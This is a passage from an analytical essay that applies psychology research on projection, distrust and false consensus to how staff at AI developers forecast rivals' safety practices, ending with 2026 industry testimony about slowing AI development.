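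Soviet officials also had some grounds for suspicion. The United States had run a large programme until 1969, and in 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins despite Nixon's order to destroy them. Some officials who professed the belief may not have held it. An official whose budget depended on an American threat had a good reason to keep asserting that there was one, which might also explain why some members of the delegation were so hard to persuade.

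The case is therefore better evidence that mirror imaging can survive in a secretive organisation than that it caused the Soviet programme. AI developers are much less secretive than Biopreparat was, and their employees change jobs and talk to each other. But an employee who knows that her own company has quietly dropped a promised test may still assume that its rivals have done the same. A favourable report on a rival from outside evaluators might not change her mind, especially if the rival had redacted some of the evidence.

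## The case that forecasters think too badly of rivals

An employee may distrust a favourable report on a rival because she believes that her colleagues care about safety and that people at the rival care about money and winning. She could believe this even if her own company has kept all its promises, so her distrust may not be projection. If she is wrong about the rival, she will underrate a competitor that takes safety as seriously as her own company does. Psychologists have found that people often see themselves as principled and others as self-interested, so her mistake could be common. Forecasters have a distrust bias when they expect others to behave worse, on average, than others actually do.

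Distrust and projection can bias a forecast in opposite directions. An Anthropic employee who assumes that OpenAI behaves as her own company does will expect thorough testing, but she will expect less if she also assumes that OpenAI's staff are less principled than her colleagues. The two errors might cancel in a single forecast.

Evidence that developers' staff project their own company's approach to safety onto rivals wouldn't rule out a distrust bias. Staff at a careful company could expect more safety investment from a rival than staff at a careless one would, and both groups could still underestimate it.

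The experiments on distrust, like those on projection, didn't involve AI developers. Their participants were mostly students and online volunteers, though some worked for large banks.

### What people think motivates others

In 1995, a test-preparation company surveyed 486 people studying for the American law school entrance exam. Sixty-four percent said they wanted to be lawyers because the work appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12% said the same of their peers, and 62% thought their peers wanted to be lawyers for the money.

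Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, called this pattern the extrinsic incentives bias. People believe others care more than they themselves do about outward rewards such as pay and job security, and less about things like learning or doing something worthwhile. Heath couldn't tell from the survey whether the future lawyers were wrong about each other, so he ran studies in which he could check.

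Heath asked 74 business students to rank eight motives by how much each mattered to them, and then to predict the average rankings of three other groups: their classmates, the managers at a Citibank call centre, and the customer service representatives who worked there. He had the real rankings, and he offered $10 to students whose predictions were accurate enough.

| Group | Students who expected an outward reward to come first | Match between students' predictions and the group's real ranking | Match between students' own rankings and the group's real ranking |
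|---|---|---|---|
| Classmates | 32% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Managers | 54% | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Representatives | 85% | −0.30 | 0.22 |

Only 22% of the students ranked an outward reward first for themselves. On average, the students expected the representatives to rank pay first and learning new things last, but the representatives ranked learning third and pay seventh. The last two columns show average correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the prediction was no better than a random order.

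About half the students thought they had won the $10, but only 12% had. They would have done better to project more, since 62% would have won if they had handed in their own rankings as predictions.

The students' wish to think well of themselves doesn't seem to fully explain the bias. Heath had 47 other business students also rate how admirable each motive was, and the bias remained after he adjusted for those ratings.

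In another study, he asked students to read about particular classmates' previous jobs and predict how those classmates would respond to different descriptions of a bonus or an assignment. When the students found a classmate's job appealing, they no longer thought that he cared more than they did about outward rewards, but they still overestimated how well he would respond to them. An alignment researcher at Anthropic might therefore judge her counterparts at OpenAI fairly well, since she could imagine enjoying their work, but judge OpenAI's head of sales less accurately, since that job may appeal to her less.

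Close contact didn't remove the bias either. Heath surveyed 25 managers and 29 representatives at the call centre, who saw each other every day. Representatives thought that even a friend on their own team cared more about outward rewards than they themselves did. But they didn't think this about their managers, and managers didn't think it about employees they had picked out as keen to learn and help customers. If these results carry over to AI, having friends at OpenAI won't protect an Anthropic employee from the bias, but the bias may be weaker against a rival with an established reputation for idealism.

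Heath checked the predictions against what people said about their own motives, and people may flatter themselves. He replied that a shrewd observer would allow for this and predict the flattering answer. That is a good defence of his result, but a forecaster of safety spending has to predict what a rival will do, and a cynical view of the rival's motives might be a better guide to its actions than to its questionnaire answers. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these results.

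A mistake about motives also doesn't always lead to a mistake about spending. Someone who wrongly thinks OpenAI's leaders care only about money could still expect them to spend heavily on safety, if she thinks lawsuits and lost customers would cost them more than the safety work.

### The assumed power of self-interest

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner studied something closer to behavior in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998). They asked students whether they would give blood for $15 and whether they would give it for nothing. With payment, 73% said yes, and without it 63% did, a difference of 10 percentage points. But the students estimated that 62% of their peers would agree with payment and only 33% without, a difference of 29 points.

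This finding has held up well. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (2021), Lyu, Ho and colleagues repeated two of the original studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, after registering their plans. Both groups overestimated the effect of payment on blood donation, by a little under 0.6 standard deviations. They also overestimated how much being a smoker affects people's views on smoking rules, by 0.75 standard deviations in one group and 0.84 in the other.

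Lyu and colleagues also found that people who are more concerned with others' needs don't make the error less often. This is some reason to doubt that employees who joined a company out of concern for others would avoid it.

*The norm of self-interest* (Miller, 2001) argues that people help sustain the error by the way they talk. In Miller's view, Western cultures treat self-interest as the normal and proper reason for acting, so people speak as if they cared about it more than they do. Because investors expect a commercial reason, the chief executive of an AI company might tell them that careful testing wins business customers, even if he would pay for the testing anyway. A rival who heard him would take it as proof that he cares about safety only while it wins customers.

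Both the original blood donation study and the replication measured what people said they would do. It is easy to say you would give blood without pay when you don't have to follow through. If many of the 63% who said yes wouldn't have donated, the estimate of 33% may have been closer to the truth than it looks.

### When the error is about oneself

In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared people's predictions with behaviour. Before a charity sale of daffodils at Cornell University, they asked students whether they would buy a flower and how many of their peers would. In another study, students who had $5 predicted how much they and others would give to charity.

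| | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Average gift out of $5 | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

The students thought they were more generous than their peers, mainly because they misjudged themselves. They overestimated their own daffodil buying by 40 points and their peers' by 13, so they were also slightly too optimistic about other people, which is the opposite of a distrust bias.

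Dunning and his colleagues have found the same thing in other situations. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they have asked people whether they and their peers would vote, give to charity or cooperate with a partner in an experiment. People consistently expect to behave better than their peers, and they predict their peers' behavior more accurately than their own.

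This changes how to interpret a gap between an employee's forecasts for her own company and for a rival. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives a 90% chance that her company would keep a costly safeguard after every competitor had dropped theirs, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would. If the right figure for both is 45%, her forecast is 5 points too high for OpenAI and 45 points too high for Anthropic. An outsider who saw only the gap might accuse her of distrusting OpenAI and try to correct this by telling her good things about OpenAI, which would make that forecast worse. She would do better to consider her own company's record, including its February 2026 change to its commitment on pausing.

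The daffodil study looked at individuals, so applying its finding to companies is a stretch. An employee can't decide alone whether her company keeps a safeguard, and she may know exactly which executives would argue against it, so she might be more realistic about her employer than the students were about themselves.

### Why misplaced distrust survives

Other experiments, in which people decide whether to honour a stranger's trust, do find a large distrust bias. In the trust game, one player has $10 and can keep it or send it to an anonymous partner. If she sends it, the experimenter turns it into $40, and the partner either splits the money evenly or keeps it all.

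*Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that about 75% of partners share the money, and that participants underestimate this figure by about 20% to 30%. Sending the $10 would then return $15 on average, but a player who thought only half of partners would share would expect to get back $10, so she might as well keep it. Senior managers of an international bank made the same error despite their business experience, underestimating their partners by at least 15% in every one of 51 seminars.

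Detlef Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggested in 2010 that people learn much more from misplaced trust than from misplaced distrust. A player who hands money to a cheat finds out when it doesn't come back, but a player who refuses to trust an honest partner never learns that he would have shared.

They tested this explanation with videos of 56 people who had already made their choice as partners. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants, each with €7.50 at stake, watched the videos and decided whether to trust each person. Some heard how every person had behaved, some heard only about the people they had trusted, and some heard nothing.

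At the start, participants underestimated how many of the people in the videos were trustworthy. Paying them for accurate estimates didn't remove this bias. According to Fetchenhauer and colleagues' later account, participants who heard about everyone in the videos had lost the bias by the end. The abstract published by the Association for Psychological Science reports only that this group became less cynical than the others. Participants who heard only about the people they had trusted stayed too pessimistic, even though everything they heard was true.

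Fetchenhauer has also considered a second explanation, which Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* sums up as "better safe than sorry". If being cheated does more harm than missing a chance to cooperate, thinking slightly too badly of people might be useful. The two explanations are compatible, but the video experiment favours the one about feedback, since better information wouldn't obviously help people whose pessimism protected them from being cheated.

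AI developers face something like the middle condition in that experiment. If a rival's safeguards fail badly, the newspapers may report it, but hardly anyone outside the company hears about it when the rival spends an extra two weeks testing a model and nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a rival makes 20 decisions about safety in a year, of which 16 are sound and four are lapses. If outsiders hear about three of the lapses but only two of the sound decisions, three of the five decisions they know about are lapses. They might conclude that the rival is careless 60% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

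But companies also advertise their precautions and hide their lapses. If outsiders hear about eight of the precautions and one of the lapses, the rival will look careless only about 11% of the time. So lopsided information could also make forecasters too trusting, depending on what becomes public. Forecasters seem more likely to be too distrustful of companies such as DeepSeek that publish little about safety than of a company that writes a blog post about every new test. They also seem more likely to underestimate precautions that are too dull to announce.

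Forecasters who know their sample is lopsided can correct for it, at least roughly, but they may not. The participants in the video experiment apparently didn't, although they knew which people they had heard about. Evaluators working inside a rival developer could supply some of the missing feedback if they published uneventful findings too.

### Why the trust game and the daffodils disagree

Students overestimated how many of their peers would buy a daffodil (43% did), while players in the trust game underestimated how many partners would share (about 75% did). One simple explanation is that people who aren't sure guess near the middle, so they overestimate how many people will do a good deed when few do, and underestimate it when most do.

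This can't explain everything, because the blood donation estimate of 33% was well below the middle. But it suggests that the direction of a forecaster's bias could depend on the practice she is forecasting. None of the companies in the AI Safety Index had run controlled trials of how much their flagship models help people cause harm, so anyone who guessed that half had was far too trusting. The same guess would be far too cynical for a basic practice that nearly every developer follows, such as training models to refuse some dangerous requests. To show a general distrust bias among AI forecasters, a researcher would need to ask about common practices as well as rare ones.

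### Distrust as an excuse

People may also think badly of others because it suits them. A developer can drop its safeguards with a clearer conscience if it believes a rival is about to do the same, because it then doesn't have to admit that it is the one being less careful.

Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Conveniently Upset*. An allocator and a seller earn ten tokens each, and the allocator divides all 20 between them. The seller chooses how to turn the tokens into money, and can accept a side payment for himself in return for a worse exchange rate for both. The allocator can take up to eight of the seller's tokens in one version of the game and up to two in the other.

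The sellers don't know about these limits, so they should behave the same way in both versions. If allocators who can take more are also more likely to think that the seller accepted the side payment, their own temptation must be causing that belief. Di Tella and colleagues found that allocators who could take more did take more, and thought worse of the sellers, even when they could win a prize for accuracy.

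Later experiments have cast doubt on this result. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar game in Cologne with 118 people, a larger sample than the original. With an even split, a seller who refused the side payment left both players with €5. If he accepted it, he got €7.50 and the allocator got €2.50. Among allocators who could take eight tokens, 57% thought their seller had accepted the side payment, compared with 86% of those who could take only two, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

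In fact, 80% of the sellers had accepted it. Verrina changed the original by using neutral language, a larger side payment and a different explanation of the limits, and these changes may have affected the results.

Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2020), in *On self-serving strategic beliefs*, compared the beliefs of players who stood to gain from cynicism with those of neutral observers. In a game they designed, they found no sign of self-serving distrust. They then repeated a version of the corruption game and found the original pattern, in which allocators who could take a lot thought worse of the sellers than allocators who could take only a little. But according to Verrina's summary, the allocators who could take a lot held about the same beliefs as people with no stake in the game, and those beliefs were closer to the truth. The two groups of allocators differed because those who could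 take only a little thought too well of the sellers.

Verrina also describes a 2022 replication by Ahumada and colleagues. It found a marginal effect on what allocators thought of their own partner, and no significant effect on its main measure, what they thought of sellers in general.

FORRT's *Conveniently Upset*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only Verrina's attempt and records it as a failure. That is a little too harsh, because Ging-Jehli and colleagues reproduced the difference between the two groups. But the evidence that temptation makes people more cynical than the facts justify is weak. In the most informative experiment, temptation only removed an overly positive view of others.

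AI developers have motives for convenient distrust. If a company has a competitor clause, its managers have a reason to judge a rival's safeguards to be weak when their own product is late. Staff at a careful company may have a subtler motive. If an employee joined Anthropic because she thought other companies were reckless, evidence that OpenAI was just as careful would weaken her reason for being there. Nobody has shown that either motive changes forecasts in AI companies. If Ging-Jehli and colleagues' result applied to AI companies, the managers with the late product might judge the rival correctly, and a safety team with no deadline might think too well of it.

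Researchers could test this by borrowing Di Tella and colleagues' design. They would ask employees of one company to forecast the same rival's safeguards, then compare the forecasts of employees whose products might be released sooner under a competitor clause with the forecasts of employees whose products it wouldn't affect. They would also need to know the rival's real safeguards to tell which group was wrong.

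### Suspicion of the September 2026 appeals

Critics such as David Sacks and Aidan Gomez interpreted the September 2026 appeals for a slower pace as commercial strategy, which is the kind of interpretation these studies examine. Sacks is a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, and Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. Sacks had made a similar charge in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that protect a company from its competitors.

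There are good grounds for this suspicion. Safety rules often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If complying with a new law cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.04% of Anthropic's reported $47 billion in annual revenue, but 10% of revenue for a company with $200 million. An agreement to limit the speed of AI development would also help the leading companies keep their lead. In most industries, antitrust authorities would soon investigate competitors who agreed to hold back new products.

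The appeals also required little sacrifice. Amodei promised to act alone only on outside evaluators, so Anthropic would give up little for the most demanding part of his plan, slowing down, unless its competitors slowed down too. A company that warns that AI is becoming dangerously powerful also tells customers that AI is powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

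A sincere leader might have done most of the same things. If he believed that slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, he would ask for a joint limit. AI stocks fell in the week after the appeals, which would be a bad result for a company preparing to sell shares. The heaviest duties in the California safety law that Anthropic supported in 2025 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to crush start-ups. The threshold is a weaker defence against the complaint of a mid-sized competitor that expects to pass it soon.

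The critics have interests too. Gomez competes with the companies whose motives he doubts, and investors like Sacks back many technology companies that would benefit from looser rules. These interests don't make the critics wrong, but a reader who discounts Amodei's account because it helps Anthropic should discount theirs for the same reason.

Some of this distrust may come from projection. In 2023, Gomez dismissed debates about whether superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity as an absurd use of time. Someone who thinks the danger is slight may project that belief onto well-informed competitors, doubt that they really fear it, and conclude that money explains what they say. Assurances that Amodei is honest might do little to change that conclusion, and evidence that the danger is real would do more.

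Companies that mix idealism with commerce may also attract more hostility than companies that make no claim to idealism. George Newman and Daylian Cain found in 2014 that people judged a mixture of charitable and commercial motives more harshly than plain self-interest. *Tainted altruism*, a preregistered replication with 501 Americans, confirmed this. Anthropic presents much the same mixture, since it sells AI models and says it exists to make AI safe. The finding is about approval, though, and people who disapprove of a company can still forecast its conduct accurately.

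A review described in The Psychologist found that negotiating groups treat the least trustworthy person on the other side as the best guide to the whole group. Staff at Anthropic might similarly judge OpenAI by whichever executive they trust least. That would be sensible if the executive is careless and has enough power to overrule hundreds of careful researchers, but a mistake if he has no say over releases.

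People tend to think cynics are clever, which may make suspicious forecasts more persuasive than they deserve to be. *The cynical genius illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht, 2019) found that people expected cynics to do better on tests of ability, but cynics generally did worse across large surveys from 30 countries. More competent people did tend to be cynical in societies where cynicism was warranted. It could also be warranted in the AI industry, given the industry's broken promises and the enormous sums of money involved.

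A developer with selfish motives may still invest in safety. If Sacks is right that Anthropic uses safety to hold off competitors, Anthropic still has a commercial reason to keep its safeguards, because dropping them would undermine that strategy. His view and a more charitable one lead to different forecasts about how Anthropic would respond to rules that would cost it more than its smaller competitors. A company that only wanted protection from competition should oppose such rules, or support them only when it expects them to fail.

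## Telling bias apart from sound inference

Suppose a researcher asks staff at five AI developers what share of its computing power a sixth company gives to safety. The true share is 6%. The staff know their own company's share, and they answer as follows:

| Own company's share | Forecast for the rival | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | −4 |
| 4% | 3% | −3 |
| 6% | 4% | −2 |
| 8% | 5% | −1 |
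| 10% | 6% | 0 |

The forecasts rise by half a percentage point for each percentage point that the forecaster's own company invests in safety, which suggests projection. They also average 4%, two percentage points too low, which suggests distrust. A researcher who surveyed only the most careful developer would find no error, because the two effects cancel out in that developer's forecast.

The two patterns can occur separately. If the staff had answered 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8%, their forecasts would still have followed their own companies' shares, but the average would have been right. If they had all answered 4%, the average would have been two points too low, but there would have been no sign of projection. The researcher needs to know the rival's true share to measure the average error, but not to measure the half-point slope.

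Neither pattern proves that the staff are biased. The rival might be unusual. If similar companies typically give 4% to safety, 4% was a sensible forecast. Only forecasts about many rivals could show whether the staff lean towards distrust. The slope might also arise because a developer that expects its rivals to spend little on safety may spend little itself. And staff who use their own company as a guide to others may be right to do so.

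### Why one's own choice is evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this kind of reasoning in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999). He imagines two people estimating the proportion of blue chips in a bag of red and blue ones. One draws a blue chip and the other draws a red one, so they should now give different estimates. If the first draw shouldn't change an estimate, neither should any later one, and even 100,000 draws would teach them nothing.

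Dawes thinks a person's own choice is like one of these draws. A student who agrees to an experimenter's request didn't select herself at random, but he sees no reason why her choice should be weaker evidence about other students than the previous participant's.

The size of the justified difference depends on what else people know. Suppose a forecaster thinks every share of people who would say yes to a request, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. To see what she should conclude from her own answer, picture a line from 0 to 1 with a cut-off at a random point. Each person also has a random point on the line, and says yes if it lies to the left of the cut-off. The share who say yes is then the position of the cut-off, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the line.

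If the forecaster says yes, her point is to the left of the cut-off. Her point and the cut-off divide the line into three gaps, and the next person's point is equally likely to fall in any of them, because all three points are random and every order is equally likely. Two of the gaps are to the left of the cut-off, so she should expect 2/3 of others to say yes. If she says no, only one gap is to the left of the cut-off, so she should expect 1/3. The estimates of two people who reason perfectly can therefore differ by 1/3 just because they made different choices.

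Now suppose the forecaster also learns the choices of ten other people, *j* of whom said yes. There are 12 points on the line (ten for the others, her own, and the cut-off), which make 13 gaps. If she said yes too, *j* + 2 of the gaps are to the left of the cut-off. If she said no, *j* + 1 are. Her forecast is therefore

(*j* + 2)/13 if she said yes, and (*j* + 1)/13 if she said no.

The justified difference has shrunk to 1/13, or about 8 points, whatever the ten people chose. If six of them said yes, she should expect 62% of people to say yes if her own answer was yes, and 54% if it was no. In general, someone who knows *n* answers including her own, *k* of them yes, should expect a share of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to say yes.

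By this standard, a false consensus effect needn't be a mistake. The differences that Ross and colleagues found, about 17 points for the short stories and 30 for the sandwich board, are smaller than 33. The students may still have reasoned badly, because they already knew something about other students, which should have made the differences smaller. Shoppers' estimates in a survey described by the research blog Data Colada are harder to defend. Those who had bought laundry detergent thought 69% of others had, while those who hadn't bought any thought 29% had. The true figure was 42%. The 40-point difference between the groups is more than the rule justifies even for people who know nothing about other shoppers.

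Using oneself as a guide can also improve forecasts. Dawes reports that students in Oregon predicted how most students at Berkeley had answered items on a personality test. They tended to be right when they predicted that the majority shared their own answer, but had no accuracy when they predicted that it differed.

### Do people give themselves too much weight?

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accepted that some projection is justified and tested whether people project more than that. Their three experiments used American students and did not concern AI.

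In the first, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements such as "I like poetry" and later estimated how many adults would agree. Compared with the truth, their estimates were systematically higher for the statements they agreed with. Someone who gives her own answers the right weight will make errors, but the errors shouldn't follow this pattern. Krueger and Clement had warned some students about the bias and shown some the correct figure after each estimate. Among students who got neither kind of help, estimates differed by about 13 points depending on whether the student agreed with the statement. Among those who got both, the difference was about 9 points, but this reduction wasn't statistically significant.

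The same experiment partly supports Dawes. The students' estimates were slightly accurate, and that accuracy disappeared once Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. The students projected too much, but they would have done worse if they hadn't projected at all.

The second experiment is easier to interpret. Ninety-seven students said whether criticism or scolding hurt them terribly, and learned how another student, supposedly chosen at random from a database, had answered. If the two disagreed, the student had seen one yes and one no, so it shouldn't have mattered which answer was her own. But students who had said yes estimated that 59% of people would say yes, and those who had said no estimated 47%. Overall, a student's own answer affected her final estimate more than twice as much as the other student's did.

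The students had some reason to give their own answers more weight than the other person's, since they knew their own were real but had only seen the other person's on a computer. They expected the other person to project nearly as much as they themselves did, but didn't correct their own estimates for it. Dawes, who defends most projection, accepts that giving oneself more weight than another person is an error.

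In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study, said whether they would have worn the sign, and estimated what percentage of people had agreed to. They then imagined learning about one participant, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who wouldn't. After they imagined 20 participants who had all agreed, the difference was still 15 points. Krueger and Clement put the justified difference at 4.55 points. Counting the student's own answer as a twenty-first observation makes it 1/23, or 4.35 points.

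But the students' largest mistake was to learn too little from the strangers. Under a uniform prior, the final estimates should have been 96% for those who would have worn the sign and 91% for those who wouldn't. They were 67% and 52%. Another 97 students were also too cautious when they estimated the share of blue chips in an urn, where their own preferences didn't matter. After 20 blue chips in a row, their average estimate was 84%, while the same prior gives 95%. People seem slow to learn from samples in general, and slower when the samples are of other people.

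A forecaster at an AI company could make the same mistake. Suppose she expects a rival to drop a safety test because her own company has dropped it, and then learns that four other developers have kept it. If she still relies mainly on her own company, her error is giving the other four too little weight, rather than treating her own company as evidence at all.

Krueger and Clement also acknowledge that most research of this kind can't show whether people think a statement is popular because they agree with it, or agree with it because they think it is popular. In the sandwich-board experiment, 43% of students who heard about the strangers first said they would wear the sign, compared with 31% of those who decided first. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the experiment doesn't rule out conformity. Conformity is a more serious concern with AI developers, who have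 commercial reasons to match what they think their rivals are doing.

### Staff who chose a careful employer

Dawes's argument applies to someone whose own case is no more special than anyone else's. An employee who joined Anthropic for its safety record is in a different position, because she would probably have found a careful employer whether most developers were careful or only one was.

Suppose a forecaster has no idea how many of six developers run a certain expensive test, so she considers every number from none to six equally likely. If she takes a job at one of them for unrelated reasons, such as its location, and then learns that it runs the test, she should expect two-thirds of the other five to run it too.

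But suppose she looked for a developer that runs the test, and would have found one if it existed. She can now infer from her employer's conduct only that at least one developer runs it. The total could be anything from one to six, so between zero and five of the other developers run the test, and the average is 2.5. She should expect half of them to run it, as she did before she knew anything about her employer, because her search left her employer's conduct with no value as evidence about rivals.

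Her colleagues' opinions are poor evidence for the same reason. If most of them joined because they feared a catastrophe, their fear shows whom Anthropic attracts but is much weaker evidence about people at xAI. Likewise, people who joined a developer because they thought the dangers were exaggerated shouldn't infer much from their colleagues' agreement.

Dawes mentions a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch in which consumers and business students predicted the results of a consumer survey. The consumers would have predicted more accurately if they had relied more on their own answers, but the business students wouldn't have, because their answers tended to be the opposite of the consumers'.

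People with unusual views may not adjust for being unusual. Krueger and Clement found essentially no relationship between how typical a student's answers were and how much she projected, so the least typical students tended to overproject the most. If AI developers' staff are like these students, those at the most careful and most careless companies will misjudge the rest of the industry more than those in the middle. But they might project less onto rivals they see as unlike themselves.

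An employee who chose her employer for its safety record can still learn things at work that help her forecast rivals. If she finds that a test takes three days instead of the three weeks she had expected, it probably takes OpenAI less time than she had assumed too. That is a reasonable basis for raising her forecast for OpenAI, and it doesn't require assuming that its leaders share her values.

### Expecting less of others without ill will

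Employees usually know much more about their own company than about a rival. Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, show that this difference in knowledge alone can make people think they are better than others. Someone who knows she did very well on a test has only weak evidence about everyone else's scores, so she should guess that others did fairly well, but less well than she did. If she knows she did very badly, she should guess that others did better.

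In one study, 255 people, mostly students, answered ten trivia questions that were either easy or hard, and estimated their own score and someone else's.

| | Actual average | Estimate of own score | Estimate of the other's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Hard quiz | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The students thought they had done slightly better than others on the easy quiz and worse on the hard one. A general tendency to think badly of others can't explain the second result. The students also projected their own scores onto others, since each extra point they scored raised their estimate of their own score by 0.72 points and their estimate of the other person's by 0.36. People can therefore project onto others and exaggerate how different they are in the same forecast. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* describes the same reversal between easy and hard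 tasks in other research on overconfidence.

In another experiment, 251 students guessed people's weights from photographs, which gave them little idea of how well they had done. Learning their own score strengthened the usual pattern. When they learned only how others had scored on average, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed, depending on the measure. But students who did the easy version and knew the average still thought they had beaten it. Unequal information can't explain that result, and Moore and Small think it probably arose because people like to see themselves favourably.

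In a third experiment, Moore and Small asked 113 people to compare two strangers instead of comparing themselves with someone else. Both strangers had taken the same quiz, but participants saw only one stranger's answers. On the easy quiz, they gave that stranger about 9.5 out of 10 and the other between 8.3 and 8.8. The scores differed little on the hard quiz, perhaps because participants didn't know enough of the answers to mark it.

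The same reasoning applies to the five developers. Their forecasts fit the earlier formula for projection exactly, with equal weight on the company's own share and on a stereotype of 2%. The stereotype may just be a starting guess about AI companies in general, with no hostility behind it. If that guess were 6%, the forecasts would be 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8%. The most careful developer's staff would still expect the rival to invest a smaller share than their own company, and the least careful developer's staff would expect it to invest a larger one.

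So unequal information can explain why staff at a careful company expect less of a rival than of themselves, but not why the five groups' forecasts together are two points too low. That error comes from the starting guess, which might be low because people at AI companies think badly of their industry, much as participants in the self-interest studies thought badly of each other's motives. Or they might have relied on a bad statistic, such as the documentary's claim that implied only about 1% of the field works on safety. A better statistic could correct forecasts based on a bad one, but it might not persuade people who were already cynical.

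### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could start with practices that outsiders can verify, such as whether a developer publishes its safety test results before release. They would ask staff at several developers to predict which practices several rivals will follow, including both common and rare ones. They would also ask what each person's own company does, since employees may be wrong about that too.

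To test for excess projection, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants whether three other developers follow a particular practice, and then ask about a fourth. If employees have no evidence beyond those three and their own company, forecasts from those whose companies follow the practice should now be 1/6, or about 17 points, higher than forecasts from those whose companies don't. A larger difference would suggest that employees give their own company too much weight. The 17-point figure depends on a uniform prior, so the researchers should also check whether an employee's own company affects her forecast more than any one of the other three does.

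Other results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Staff who joined for safety reasons rely less on their own company's conduct than staff who joined for other reasons | Sound inference |
| Staff at careless developers expect rivals to be more careful than their own company | Unequal information |
| Staff are too pessimistic about both common and rare practices, even after learning accurate facts about the industry | Distrust |
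| Staff judge the same safety record more harshly when it carries a rival's name | Distrust, or knowledge of the rival's past conduct |

Researchers could check the last result by choosing rivals with similar records of keeping promises.

A survey of 500 employees at five developers might look much more informative than it was, because it would contain only five different values for a company's own safety effort. Following people who change jobs could help. A researcher could ask someone moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic to forecast OpenAI's safety effort just before the move and again six months later. If job-changers' forecasts consistently moved towards their new employers' level, projection or sound inference would be a more likely cause than spending decisions, since few new employees set a company's safety budget. The researcher would also need to ask what the job-changers had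 learned about OpenAI in the meantime, because new colleagues who used to work there could have changed their forecasts.

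## How forecasts of developers' safety conduct have turned out

Nobody seems to have published a survey in which AI developers' staff estimate how much their rivals spend on safety, or how many of their own colleagues want to slow down. xAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions surveying employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI", but its examples are capability gains and benchmark results, not what other companies do about safety.

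The closest surveys are of AI researchers in general, not just developers' staff. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 671 published AI researchers answered questions about other people's concerns about AI, but concern about AI isn't the same as spending on safety.

In a newer survey, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. These figures cover only the researchers' own opinions. To detect a bias, Cybernews would also have had to ask them what they thought the others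 would answer. If they had guessed 20% when the true figure was 40%, they would have underestimated each other's caution.

### Testimony from inside the developers

People who have worked at more than one developer can compare them without guessing what happens inside a rival. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. His view counts against the idea that Anthropic's staff always see their own company as the careful one. But he gave no figures for either company's safety effort, and someone who made the same move and was happy at Anthropic would have had less reason to speak publicly.

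Coxon also wrote that the people building AI think it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", as The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. Others in the industry partly supported this claim. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could do so.

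None of them said how many researchers hold this belief. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes one Anthropic employee who wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The employee may have been right about the people in the chat, but worried employees probably talk mostly to other worried employees, and someone with a false consensus bias would write the same sentence.

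John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have thought that staff at AI companies were unsure of each other's views. When he signed the employees' open letter of July 2026, he wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The letter would have added little common knowledge if staff at every company had already known how their counterparts felt.

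Sam Altman came closer to making a forecast in the week Coxon resigned, when he told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down together with other developers but that some might not agree, according to The Business Times. Within days, the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly supported pacing in some form. Their support doesn't show that Altman was too pessimistic, because he gave no probability and a rival can endorse a slowdown without slowing down.

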